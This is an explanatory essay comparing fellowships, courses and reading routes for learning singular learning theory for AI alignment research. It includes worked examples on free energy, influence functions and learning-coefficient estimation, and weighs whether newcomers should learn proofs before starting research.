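Fellows usually work in a team with two to four other people. The team meets both mentors weekly, and each fellow meets at least one mentor individually every other week, which comes to only five or six individual meetings over the main programme. The mentors also help with obstacles between meetings, but fellows arrange their own calls with teammates for programming and debugging, so a good part of the teaching probably comes from the team.

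The change in selection matters for beginners. A 10-hour task lets someone with no publications show that they can do research, though it favours people who already program well. Asking for publications takes less of applicants' time, but it favours people who have already been supervised elsewhere. It is unclear whether the later stream will run again, since Timaeus's leaders have moved to Resolution.

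### What the projects require

MATS gives an empirical and a theoretical example of projects for the later stream. An empirical project might use Bayesian influence functions to study or improve unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. A theoretical project might prove convergence properties of samplers in the same family as SGLD, which Hitchcock and Hoogland left as an open problem. Most projects combine experiment and theory.

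Other topics include locating the structures inside a model responsible for generalisation and finding changes to the data that bring out harmful outputs. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The mentors want to predict what fraction of harmful code is enough to cause it.

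A fellow can make a start on that question with the free energy formula alone. Suppose a fraction p of n training examples is harmful code. One region of parameter space contains solutions that ignore the harmful pattern, and these have an extra loss of Δ on each harmful example. Another region contains solutions that have learned the pattern, and its learning coefficient is higher by D. The second region has the lower free energy when

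npΔ > D log n

If Δ = 0.1 and D = 10, the posterior switches at 9.2% harmful code when n = 10,000 and at 1.2% when n = 100,000. The number of harmful examples needed rises only from 921 to 1,151. A fellow could test this by training models on data sets of different sizes. If the prediction failed, the reason might just be that gradient descent doesn't follow the posterior.

Bayesian influence functions take a little more work. Let ℓᵢ(w) = −log p(xᵢ|w) be the loss on training example i. Give the example a weight cᵢ, normally 1, so that the posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−Σ cᵢℓᵢ(w)). Let g(w) be any quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question. Differentiating the posterior average of g gives

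dE[g]/dcᵢ = −Cov(g, ℓᵢ)

where the covariance is over the posterior. A fellow can therefore sample weights around a trained model, record g and the training losses at each step, and estimate the effect of every training example without retraining.

For the normal model with mean μ, a flat prior and g = μ, the formula gives (xᵢ − X̄)/n, where X̄ is the sample average. If 100 observations average 0 and one of them is 2, the formula predicts that removing the 2 lowers the estimated mean by 0.02. The actual decrease is 2/99, or about 0.0202.

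This derivation uses one derivative and no algebraic geometry, which is a good argument for starting with a project. An experienced mentor is most useful for judging whether the sampler has explored the right region, which a fellow can't determine from the derivation.

### The Iliad Intensive

Iliad, a nonprofit for foundational alignment research, runs a full-time course called the Intensive and a separate Fellowship for research under a mentor. Iliad describes the Intensive as similar to ARENA but with more mathematics and less coding. The standard version runs from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, for four weeks. Excluding breaks, that is about 6.5 hours of learning a day, or 130 hours in total. Sessions include lectures, reading, discussions, and mathematical and coding exercises that students do alone or in pairs.

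The April 2026 cohort met in London and had 16 students, selected from 40 applicants. Iliad then scheduled five more Intensives for 2026 in London and Berkeley, including a three-week version in August. Students receive $5,000 towards travel and housing.

Iliad selects mainly for mathematical ability. In the comments on *Announcing*, its first call for applications, the organisers said that a physics degree and some proof-based courses were sufficient. They told another applicant, who had taken calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this background would probably have been enough for April. Iliad says later rounds have become more competitive.

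The materials that Iliad published in May 2026 cover singular learning theory in one day, module B.3. Students begin with three qualitative descriptions of degeneracy, based on the map from parameters to functions, the Fisher information matrix, and the curvature of the loss. They then define the local learning coefficient through the volume law, and finish with Watanabe's free energy formula as a case study of how degeneracy affects learning. The module is close to Carroll's first two posts, with the local learning coefficient as the main quantity.

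The three qualitative definitions of degeneracy can give different results, as two earlier models show. The model with mean μ³ is degenerate at μ = 0 by the Fisher information and the curvature but not by the map, and the model with means on a parabola is degenerate only by the curvature. Even when a model is degenerate by all three definitions, they don't give the exponent λ, so students also need a quantitative definition.

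The published materials include self-contained lecture notes on the theory, and mathematical exercises with solutions. Each module has a list of prerequisites, a faster route through the content and suggestions for further study. The general prerequisites are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science, but not algebraic geometry. The topics listed for B.3 don't include estimating the local learning coefficient by sampling, so a student who wants to do this should also work through the devinterp notebooks.

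The next module covers training dynamics, which Watanabe's books leave out. Students look at how stochastic gradient descent can favour simple solutions, and at another explanation of grokking. In this explanation, a network starts in a "lazy" regime, where its internal features barely change, and generalises when it moves to a "rich" regime, where they change substantially. This is useful after the previous day's material, because a student who knows only the free energy formula may assume that every sudden change in training is a phase transition of the posterior.

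The theory comes up again in module B.5, on data attribution, which compares Bayesian influence functions with classical ones. The classical method estimates how far the fitted parameter moves when an example's weight changes. It divides the gradient of that example's loss by the second derivative of the total loss. In the μ³ model, if the data average 0, the fitted parameter is μ = 0. The gradient and the second derivative are both zero there, so the method gives 0/0.

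The Bayesian version is still defined. With a flat prior, the influence of xᵢ on the predicted mean μ³ is xᵢ times the posterior variance of μ³. That variance is 1/(3n), compared with 1/n for the mean in the regular model, so each observation has a third of the influence it has in the regular model. This factor of 1/3 equals 2λ, the effective number of parameters of the μ³ model.

Participants in April mostly liked the course and recommended it, but Iliad acknowledges that the teaching was uneven and that the choice of topics didn't convince everyone. Some unevenness is hard to avoid when about 20 people write the materials and the subject changes every day. The theory gets only a single day, so a student who gets lost in the morning has little time to catch up.

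### The Iliad Fellowship

The Fellowship grew out of a six-week residency in London in January and February 2026, which PIBBSS, another research organisation, ran with Iliad. The residency offered 35 possible projects. "Simplicity and Degeneracy" and "Free Energy and Conductance" are the closest by title to singular learning theory, and both were among the more developed directions. Other projects were on subjects as distant as voting and decision theory. A fellow in such a programme learns singular learning theory only if the project and mentor require it.

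Iliad extended the research period to three months and aimed the Fellowship at people with a doctorate, or equivalent research experience, in mathematics, physics or a related field. Strong performance in the Intensive can also lead to a place, and the organisers warn that admission is hard without either the Intensive or substantial mathematical research experience.

Iliad's autumn call, *Announcing* (2026), was for one cohort running from 7 September to 4 December, with a monthly allowance of $6,000. Fellows in that cohort could drop in on Intensive lectures. Iliad (2026) then added three cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, starting in October, November and December, with a choice of London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

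Ogar (2026), in *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety*, reports that fellows are meant to finish with a fleshed-out research proposal. The residency had the same goal, and Iliad then helped its participants apply for 6 to 24 months of further funding. A proposal suits a mathematician who can already do research and needs a good problem in a new field. A beginner may learn more from finishing a small experiment, including the parts that go wrong.

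### Six weeks in Sydney

Murfet, Susan Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson organised the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, for researchers from 3 November to 12 December 2025. It had talks and question sessions, but no set course or assigned projects. On the programme's page, the organisers write that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". Their main aim was to set out guiding questions with the help of AI experts.

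In one of several talks on singular learning theory, Edmund Lau presented a two-part code, in which the sender transmits a rounded parameter and then the data. The learning coefficient determines the length of the first part. Suppose n = 10,000, the true mean is 0, and the prior is uniform between −1 and 1. A parameter is precise enough if K is below 1/n, which gives an interval of length 0.028 for the model with mean μ and 0.48 for the model with mean μ³. An efficient code uses about −log₂ of the interval's prior probability, which is 6.1 bits for the first model and 2.0 for the second. The second model, which is singular, needs fewer bits because the sender can round its parameter more coarsely.

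Hitchcock spoke about how long a sampler stays near its starting point. If it leaves before the run ends, the estimate no longer describes the neighbourhood the researcher wanted to measure. Hitchcock derived approximations to this time for two special classes of loss function. Chris Elliott presented experiments that use the learning coefficient in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards.

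Simon Pepin Lehalleur gave his introductory talk on the theory on 9 December, three days before the programme ended and after Lau and Elliott had spoken. A mathematician who arrived in November without any background in the theory would have had to prepare elsewhere. The programme seems to have been better at showing trained mathematicians what problems exist than at teaching them the basics.

In a second talk, Pepin Lehalleur covered two problems that would suit such people. Watanabe's proof gives a more precise expansion of the posterior than the usual formula, and researchers may need its finer terms to justify susceptibilities, a main tool in the later MATS stream. The theory also doesn't by itself explain how the computational structure of whatever produced the data affects the geometry of K(w). That link is central to the hope of using the theory for interpretability.

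### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Length | Selection | Taught content | Contact with mentors | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier MATS stream | 10–12 weeks in the current format | 10-hour research task, with priority for software skills | Notebooks as a starting point | Weekly group meeting, more frequent one-to-one contact | Research project |
| Later MATS stream | 10–12 weeks | Publications and technical background | Timaeus's guide, read beforehand | Weekly team meeting, one-to-one every two weeks | Research project |
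| Iliad Intensive | 3–4 weeks | Mathematical ability | Up to 20 one-day modules, one of them on the theory | Teachers change with the subject | Coursework |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11–14 weeks | Doctoral-level research experience, or the Intensive | Intensive lectures for some cohorts | A project mentor | Research proposal |
| Sydney focus period | 6 weeks | Not specified | Talks and question sessions | Informal | Guiding questions for the field |

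If it runs again, the later MATS stream is the closest match for someone who has research experience and wants to apply the theory to neural networks. The Intensive is better for a mathematician who hasn't yet decided between singular learning theory and the rest of alignment research. Neither is a good way to learn the whole theory.

### Proofs, breadth and access

Fellows can finish a project without following a proof of the free energy formula. Neither MATS stream requires this, and the topics listed for Iliad's module don't include resolution of singularities or the argument that handles the randomness of the data. The gap matters little in an experiment that compares two checkpoints of one model with the same settings, but it is serious when a fellow wants to justify a new estimator or know whether the formula still applies under different assumptions.

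An ordinary lecture course shows how much time the proofs take. *Singular Learning Theory 2026* (Windisch, 2026) lists 13 one-hour lectures at KU Leuven in Belgium, about twice the teaching time of Iliad's day. The third lecture introduced schemes and analytic spaces, the fourth covered resolution of singularities, and two lectures went to proving the free energy formula. The final lectures covered methods for calculating λ. Windisch offered online attendance by email and provides lecture notes, so a fellow with a theoretical project could use the course to learn the proofs.

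Supervised projects can also include some of this reading. A project on symmetry and degeneracy at LOGML, a summer school on geometry and machine learning, was open to people with no background in algebraic geometry. Its references, listed in LOGML's *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks*, include Watanabe's 2018 book and two recent papers on transformers.

Each programme leaves different gaps. A MATS fellow may spend three months on one tool and never calculate a learning coefficient by hand. They also learn the subject from people who developed the tool and may hear few objections to it. MATS partly makes up for this with a shared office, talks and study groups with fellows from other streams. Students in the Intensive see many rival approaches but spend only about 5% of the course on singular learning theory.

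The biggest limitation of these programmes is access. Most require people to spend weeks or months in London or the Bay Area, and their full-time schedules are hard to combine with a job or caring for a family. Iliad's allowances help with the cost, but its organisers can't provide visas. They have written letters of invitation for some participants, but can't guarantee that these will be enough at the border.

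People without a place can still use the teaching materials. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) say they published *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* partly for independent study. A commenter on Iliad's July copy of the post reports that participants in another fellowship, Dovetail, liked the document when it was on their reading list. But solutions to exercises can't replace a mentor's judgement about which question to work on or when to abandon it.

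The selection task from the earlier MATS stream is a good exercise for someone in this position. A student can choose a small question, start from a devinterp notebook, stop after 10 hours and write up the results, including the failed runs. Researchers can also respond much more easily to two or three pages with plots of the sampling runs than to a general request for mentorship.

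## Whether proofs should come before research

Watanabe's graduate students spend most of their course on mathematical tools before they reach learning theory. MATS fellows start with a project and may never follow a proof of the free energy formula. Listing the premises of each side's argument makes it easier to see where they disagree.

The argument for learning the proofs first is:

1. Watanabe's theorems hold only under certain conditions.
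2. Research on neural networks often goes beyond those conditions, or uses models for which nobody can check them.
3. Researchers who have not followed the proofs cannot tell when a failed condition changes the answer.
4. Their experiments and colleagues will not reliably reveal the mistake.

The argument for starting research first is:

5. Most useful work at present needs only the concepts and an estimator.
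6. Researchers will notice when a project needs a proof.
7. They can learn the proof at that point.
8. Learning every proof in advance takes time that they could put to better use.

### When a theorem stops applying

Premise 1 is true, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. Nobody can check relatively finite variance for a language model. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet described a further problem to Filan, which is that the smaller terms left out of the free energy formula could prevent a predicted phase transition even in a toy model.

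Reading the proofs doesn't solve these problems or explain how the posterior relates to training by gradient descent. Murfet's group had to study real networks instead. In language models with about three million parameters, they found four or five stages of training, mostly invisible in the loss curve.

People disagree mostly about premise 3. A theorem's conditions are usually sufficient but not necessary, so its formula may still hold when one fails. Suppose a normal model has mean w√|w| and the true mean is 0. Then K(w) = |w|³/2, which has no power series at w = 0, so Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover it. Yet the interval where K is below ε shrinks as ε^(1/3), and a direct calculation confirms that the complexity term is (1/3) log n, as the formula would predict. But in the earlier example with a prior proportional to exp(−1/w²), the formula fails badly because the prior has no power series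 at w = 0.

A student who understands the volume law can tell these cases apart without any proof, but one who knows only the list of conditions can't. Under that prior, the probability of the region K < ε shrinks faster than any power of ε, so there is no exponent λ.

The model with means on a parabola is harder. Its volume law gives a value of λ but does not show that sampling noise can make the formula fail. To anticipate this failure, a student has to know the step where Watanabe uses relatively finite variance to control the random data. Lang's mistake about averaging Z, in the summary of a summit lecture, was also about random data. Premise 3 is therefore convincing for the part of the proof that deals with randomness, but much weaker for resolution of singularities and its background, which take up more than twice as many pages of the 2009 book.

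Two published mistakes are relevant to premise 4. One is a flawed comparison by Lau and colleagues, which Hitchcock and Hoogland later fixed. The mistake was about what a formula measures, so reading the formula's statement carefully would have been enough to avoid it.

The other mistake is in the 2020 preprint by Murfet's group, who knew the theory well. Their estimates of λ were far too low, probably because of a sampling problem. Two cases are too few to show how often colleagues catch such errors, but studying the proof of the free energy formula probably wouldn't have prevented either one.

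### What employers and projects require

The best evidence for premise 5 comes from hiring. In 2025, Timaeus advertised for a research engineer to help scale experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. It expected some familiarity with its research but no in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory. It wanted a relevant bachelor's degree, strong software engineering and a record of building research infrastructure. In its January 2026 hiring round, Timaeus kept this policy and extended it to research scientists, who needed a graduate degree or equivalent, a strong mathematical background and research experience.

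So the organisation most committed to the theory thought people could become productive before learning it in depth. This doesn't show that the work can be done without that knowledge, since Murfet directed the research and the scientists could ask him. An employer that required applicants to know the proofs would also have had very few to choose from. The 2025 advertisement lists theoretical foundations among the research areas, and a project in that area may well require a proof. Premise 5 seems right for most of the jobs on offer but wrong for some of the projects.

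Mentors' preferences are less informative. MATS (2026) analysed its own admissions and found that streams in empirical interpretability gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, and that a coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors later rated them. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. These figures give little reason to think that anyone can identify the best researchers from their backgrounds, though mentors may be right to prefer mathematicians.

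Premise 6 is doubtful because a concept can seem clear and still mislead. Some alignment researchers have equated simplicity with short description length when reasoning about what training favours. Murfet told Filan that this is wrong for the Bayesian posterior. The learning coefficient matches description length when K is locally a sum of squares, but in other cases it can also favour solutions that tolerate small errors.

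For example, suppose one solution depends on four parameters, with K a sum of four squares, and another depends on six, with K a sum of six fourth powers. The first has the shorter description, but its λ is 2, while the second has λ = 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. At n = 10,000, the complexity terms are 18.4 and 13.8, so the posterior favours the second solution, despite its longer description, if both fit equally well and the constants are similar. A researcher who thinks of λ as description length would see no reason to look for a proof. But a few minutes spent working through a small example is enough to expose the problem.

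Some evidence supports premise 7. One learner watched the summit's Low lectures and then wrote *A short ‘derivation’ of Watanabe's Free Energy Formula*, a proof sketch about as thorough as an experimental physics lecture. Murfet got nothing from the 2009 book when he first picked it up. He understood it years later, after research on how neural networks improve with scale had given him a reason to return to it, though he was already an algebraic geometer. Suzuki estimates that reading the book takes a year, and a fellowship lasts about three months, so most fellows could learn only the part of a proof that their project needs.

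Premise 8 depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. Iliad gives short timelines as its reason for bringing people into the field quickly. If only a few years remain, a year of reading takes up a large share of them. That is a good reason not to work through the whole 2009 book before starting research, but it is not a good reason to skip spending a week on the argument about random data.

### Six researchers and their papers

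The careers of people who have published on the theory are another kind of evidence. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, lists several of these people with their recent papers.

| Researcher | Route | Paper | Knowledge the paper used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Algebraic geometer, self-taught in the statistics | *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) | Watanabe's theorems as stated, and sampling |
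| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Master's thesis, seminar speaker | *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (2024) | Equivalent parameters of tanh networks, and algorithms |
| Liam Carroll | Master's thesis on phase transitions | *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) | The trade-off in the free energy formula, and the LLC estimator |
| Jesse Hoogland | MATS fellow | *From Global to Local* (2025) | Exact local coefficients of deep linear networks, and samplers |
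| Zhongtian Chen | Doctoral student of Murfet | *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) | Tensor decompositions, and new theory about the estimator |
| William Troiani | Student of Murfet | *Programs as Singularities* (2025) | Mathematical logic, and the geometry of K near a program |

Murfet worked on algebraic geometry, with some connections to string theory and logic, before finding Watanabe's work. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* that he found it a few years before he became interested in AI safety. He had already learned the geometry for unrelated reasons, and he picked up statistics and empirical processes when he needed them. He didn't answer Gietelink Oldenziel's first email about alignment, and he credits Farrugia-Roberts, then his student, with much of the change in his thinking.

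Hoogland took nearly the opposite route. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training while he was a fellow in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, not one on singular learning theory. He then helped organise the 2023 summit and the conference that followed, and founded Timaeus. His paper with Hitchcock is mainly a test of samplers, but it depends on knowing exactly which coefficient a theorem gives.

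Troiani's paper grew partly out of a conversation with logicians at the Oxford conference in November 2023, during which he and Murfet had the idea of linking the learning coefficient to error correction. Neither a reading list nor a project plan would have led them to this idea, and they needed to know a lot of mathematics to recognise that it was worth pursuing.

Of the papers that use the LLC, the one by Carroll and his coauthors needed the least of Watanabe's proofs. They used the trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why a transformer first learns a general solution and then replaces it with a specialised one, and tested the explanation by estimating the LLC. Chen and Murfet needed more of the proofs to study which patterns in the data an LLC estimate can detect at a given temperature. Anyone using the estimator might ask this question, but they couldn't answer it by running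 the estimator.

Murfet is an author of four of the six papers, which suggests that a newcomer can contribute without knowing the proofs if a colleague knows them. It may therefore be a mistake to frame the question around individuals, as in the two arguments. But the table includes only six people whose work succeeded, not students who tried either order and gave up, and four of the six studied under the same mathematician. It is also unclear how many of the six had followed the free energy proof before starting.

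### What the programmes report

MATS has published several sets of outcome figures. They cover all its streams together, so there is no separate result for singular learning theory.

| Group | Number | Published | Working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni of the first four programmes, surveyed in 2024 | 72 | 68% | 78% |
| Extension of the Winter 2023–24 programme | 36 | 75% | 61% full-time |
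| Alumni surveyed in 2025, cohorts 4.0 to 8.1 | 106 | 64% | Unclear |
| MATS's summary for 2026 applicants | 446 fellows | Not given | About 80% |

In the 2024 survey, 46% of the alumni MATS was studying responded, and 78% of those respondents worked on alignment. The share among all the alumni would be 36% if none of the others worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Alumni also reported two outcomes directly related to singular learning theory, the founding of Timaeus and the organisation of two conferences on the theory and alignment. The person who reported the founding of Timaeus thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

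MATS's 75% figure for the extension counts papers, forum posts and code, and conferences accepted 57% of those results. The 64% for 2025 combines cohorts ranging from 33% to 100%, partly because recent fellows have had less time to publish. The employment figures in the MATS survey are hard to interpret. For the latest cohort, 94% of respondents were listed at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier laboratories. MATS warns that people who answer such surveys tend to be the engaged and successful ones. The same caution applies to the figure of about 80% MATS gives applicants.

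Even accurate figures would not show what the training contributed. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for the winter programme in which Murfet and Hoogland first mentored. Of the fellows, 24% said they would otherwise have done alignment research on their own, and another 13% said they would have done it with a mentor. Nobody followed the rejected applicants for comparison. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with better skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 24 with professional connections. Neither the CV nor the connections depend on when a fellow learns the proofs.

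Iliad has less to report because its Intensive began only in April 2026. Iliad describes a tenfold rise in applicants per cohort between April and September and quotes enthusiastic students, but gives no career outcomes. Demand for a course is not evidence that its order of teaching works. The field is also small. The page that lists the papers gives an estimate of 10 to 50 full-time equivalents working on learning dynamics and developmental interpretability, and only some of them use Watanabe's theory.

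### Problems before instruction

Education researchers have compared the two orders directly, though not for this subject. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 53 studies of whether students learn a new concept better by attempting problems before or after a lesson. Students who started with problems did better by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile of the other group. The advantage was larger, up to 0.58, when teachers followed a design called productive failure, in which students first struggle with a problem and the teacher then builds the lesson on their attempts. Children in roughly the second to fifth grades did better with the lesson first.

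These studies support giving students a problem such as Furman's two regions before proving the free energy formula, but not skipping the proof, because the students all got the lesson soon afterwards. The studies also mostly concern school pupils and undergraduates learning one concept over a short period. The effect could be much smaller or reversed for a graduate student who has to combine geometry, probability and analysis over several months.

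### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems now prove research-level theorems, which supports both sides of the argument. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians into alignment through open problems that require no experience in the field, and treats AI as a collaborator in finding proofs. A researcher who needs a lemma about a sampler may no longer need to spend months learning to prove it, which makes premise 7 more plausible. But Levine also describes a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 lecture, likewise explains that proof assistants can check a proof but not whether the statement means what its author intended. A correct proof of the free energy formula under relatively finite variance would not show that a language model satisfies that condition.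 Understanding the conditions therefore becomes a larger share of the researcher's job, as the proofs-first side would expect. Formal proof can help with this too. *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, which concerns a different theory with the same initials, took 500 hours of human supervision for about 30,000 lines of code, and exposed unstated assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks. A student could learn a lot about a theorem by asking an AI system to remove one condition at a time and find a counterexample.

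### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test would randomly assign students with similar mathematical training to one of two six-week programmes. One group would spend two weeks on the proofs and four on a project. The other would start the project on the first day, with the same mentors and computing budget, and could take up to two weeks of the same proof lessons whenever they chose. The organisers could test premises 6 and 7 directly by recording who asked for a proof and whether they asked in time.

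At the end, both groups would be given unfamiliar models, some of which break a condition of the theorem, and asked to say whether the formula still holds. They would also get several sampling runs with hidden faults. Judges who did not know which group each project came from would grade the projects, and the organisers would check on everyone's research two years later, including people who dropped out. If the second group did as well on the unfamiliar models and produced better projects, the case for proofs first would be much weaker. If its projects were better but its members often trusted the formula where it fails, teams would have good reason to include someone who knows the proofs.

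The main obstacle is the number of students. Detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations with the usual 80% probability takes about 120 people in each group. Iliad's August 2026 Intensive had around 37 participants, and a trial with a single cohort of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. But Iliad hopes to run two cohorts a month in 2027 if funding and applications allow. At 37 students per cohort, four months would supply enough people.

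## Gaps that the courses share

No single course covers everything that research on neural networks requires. In this table, "absent" means that a topic doesn't appear in a course's published contents, syllabus or materials, though a lecturer or mentor may still cover it.

| Route | Proof of the free energy formula | Calculating λ | Posterior and gradient descent | Real sample sizes | Checking an LLC estimate | Other theories of generalisation |
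|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 book | Taught | Taught | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| 2018 book and Suzuki's exercises | Taught | Mentioned | Absent | Taught | Absent | Absent |
| Lin's thesis | Mentioned | Taught | Absent | Taught | Absent | Absent |
| Metauni seminar, sessions 1–25 | Taught | Taught | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Carroll's posts | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
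| Timaeus's guide, exercises and notebooks | Mentioned | Taught | Mentioned | Mentioned | Taught | Absent |
| MATS streams | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Taught | Absent |
| Iliad Intensive | Absent | Mentioned | Taught | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| KU Leuven lectures, 2026 | Taught | Taught | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Students have several good sources for learning the proofs and how to calculate λ, but far fewer for the other four topics. Hardly any source gives them a way to check their work.

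### From the posterior to a trained network

Gradient descent can end far from where the posterior concentrates according to Watanabe's theorems. This happens even in the normal model with mean ab and true mean 0, where the loss is a²b²/2 plus a constant. Every point on either axis minimizes the loss, but the posterior concentrates around the origin as the data grow. Gradient descent with very small steps changes a at the rate −ab² and b at the rate −a²b, so a² − b² stays constant. A run that starts at a = 1 and b = 0.5 therefore ends near a = 0.87 and b = 0, however much data there is.

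Results about loss on new data have the same limitation. Murfet explained on AXRP that the λ/n formula applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas engineers measure the test error of one trained network. Connecting the two would require showing that the end points of many training runs are distributed roughly like samples from the posterior. In 2024, Murfet did not expect this to be shown soon.

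The question was still open in 2026. Levine calls it central, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link between the theory and stages of training as conjectural. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out another difference, that Watanabe's geometry is that of the population loss, an average over the true distribution, while stochastic gradient descent works on the loss of one fixed data set. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains that, in practice, researchers treat the neighbourhood of the weights at each point in training as a region that a posterior could favour. This gives them something to measure, but it assumes the link between the theory and training.

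Experts disagree about how much this matters. Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, thinks gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling for the difference to be minor. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a commenter objected that networks learning modular addition sometimes memorise the examples even though they could have found the general rule. Skalse answered that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, and asked whether networks find it more often than that probability predicts. A good student project would be to train a small network a few hundred times, count how often it reaches each solution, and compare the counts with samples from the posterior.

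The Iliad Intensive comes closest to filling this gap because it has a module on training dynamics. Timaeus's guide, *Learn about SLT*, also lists a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues that compares Bayesian and training transitions in a toy model.

### From limits to real sample sizes

The posterior for the model with mean ab concentrates at the origin very slowly. Suppose a and b have uniform priors between −1 and 1, and ignore sampling noise. The square where both are within 0.1 of zero holds 1% of the prior, about 14% of the posterior at n = 10,000, and about 53% at n = 100 million. A student who has learned only that the posterior concentrates at the worst singularity would expect the square to hold far more of the posterior.

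Large networks have a further problem. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that at finite data the error in the approximation can be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. For example, suppose two regions fit the data equally well, each with a million curved directions, and the valley in one is 10% wider in every direction. Its volume is larger by a factor of 1.1 to the power of a million, which lowers its free energy by about 95,000. At n = 10,000, the other region's λ would have to be about 10,000 lower to offset this. The free energy formula puts such differences in a term that stays bounded as n grows but can still be enormous.

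Wang and Yang (2026) also point out, in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, that most of the theory's results keep the number of parameters fixed while the data grow, so they don't apply directly to models with more parameters than observations. They derive finite-sample bounds on the average loss of parameters drawn from a posterior, using λ as the measure of complexity. They apply these bounds to matrix completion and ReLU networks and find them much tighter than classical ones. This narrows the gap, but an upper bound on the loss can't show when the posterior will move from one region to another.

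Murfet thinks how accurate the limit is must be settled empirically. He told Skalse that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model, but that nobody knew whether it would do so for language models. Lin's thesis is the best preparation for testing the formula's accuracy, since students can compare exact marginal likelihoods with the approximation. The 2018 book's numerical examples make a similar comparison for loss on new data.

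### Judging an estimate

In 2024, Murfet said that estimates of the local learning coefficient were accurate in deep linear networks but that for language models "we have basically no idea". He thought the absolute values for these models were probably wrong, and trusted changes in the estimate more.

Researchers have since applied the method more widely. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite useful results from language models with up to 100 million parameters, and a summary of 2024 on Murfet's Alignment Forum page reports that Timaeus had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. Neither source shows that the estimated values are accurate, because no one knows the true coefficients of these models. Hitchcock and Hoogland's 2025 benchmark narrowed the gap for deep linear networks. Timaeus's notebooks are the best place to practise.

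The volume law also gives a check that takes only a few lines of code. Let t = nβ(L(w) − L(w*)), the quantity the estimator averages. The check assumes that the multiplicity is 1, the pull towards w* is weak, and sampling noise is negligible. The volume near a given t is then proportional to t^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by e^(−t). So t has a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal λ, and the variance divided by the mean should be about 1.

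In the earlier example, too strong a pull (γ = 100) made both estimates far too low. The ratio there is 0.23 for the model with mean μ and 0.01 for the model with mean μ³, so the check catches both errors. The check has to use the loss on the full data set, because noise from small batches would inflate the variance. A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that an estimate is right, because the sampler could drift to another region where the ratio is also near 1. In a real network, the ratio may also differ from 1 because the shape of the loss landscape changes away from the trained weights.

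The same distribution gives a rough margin of error. With λ = 15 and 1,000 independent draws, the standard error is √(15/1000), or about 0.12. Successive steps of a sampler are correlated, so the real error will be larger.

### The contrast with classical theory

Introductions to the theory usually say that classical statistics measures complexity by counting parameters, while Watanabe uses λ. A reader of *dslt 0 distilling singular learning theory* asked Carroll for an extra post explaining the classical theory in its own terms. Carroll replied with a list of contrasts between the singular and classical theories, drawn almost entirely from regular Bayesian statistics and BIC. Another reader called the claim about counting parameters "a bit of a strawman", because VC theory, a central part of classical learning theory, doesn't count them.

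The VC dimension of a classifier is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. A classifier that labels x positive when x > ab has two parameters but a VC dimension of 1. A classifier that uses the sign of sin(wx) has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

As the same reader conceded, VC theory still fails to explain why neural networks generalise. Levine gives the standard reason, that large networks can fit random labels. A network that can fit any labelling of its n training points has a VC dimension of at least n, which makes the usual bound useless. Levine, too, describes the classical bounds as counting parameters, a simplification still in use in 2026.

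λ can distinguish between models that contain exactly the same distributions, such as those with means μ and μ³. Any measure that depends only on the set of distributions gives both the same value, but their average excess losses under Bayesian prediction differ, at about 1/(2n) for μ and 1/(6n) for μ³. However, λ depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows, whereas a VC bound holds for every distribution.

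### Erdil's counting argument

Ege Erdil asked in June 2023 whether the theory needed its geometry at all. In *My impression of singular learning theory*, Erdil treats a network as a string of N bits and counts how many of the 2^N settings produce each function f. The complexity of f is

c(f) = N log 2 − log(number of settings that produce f)

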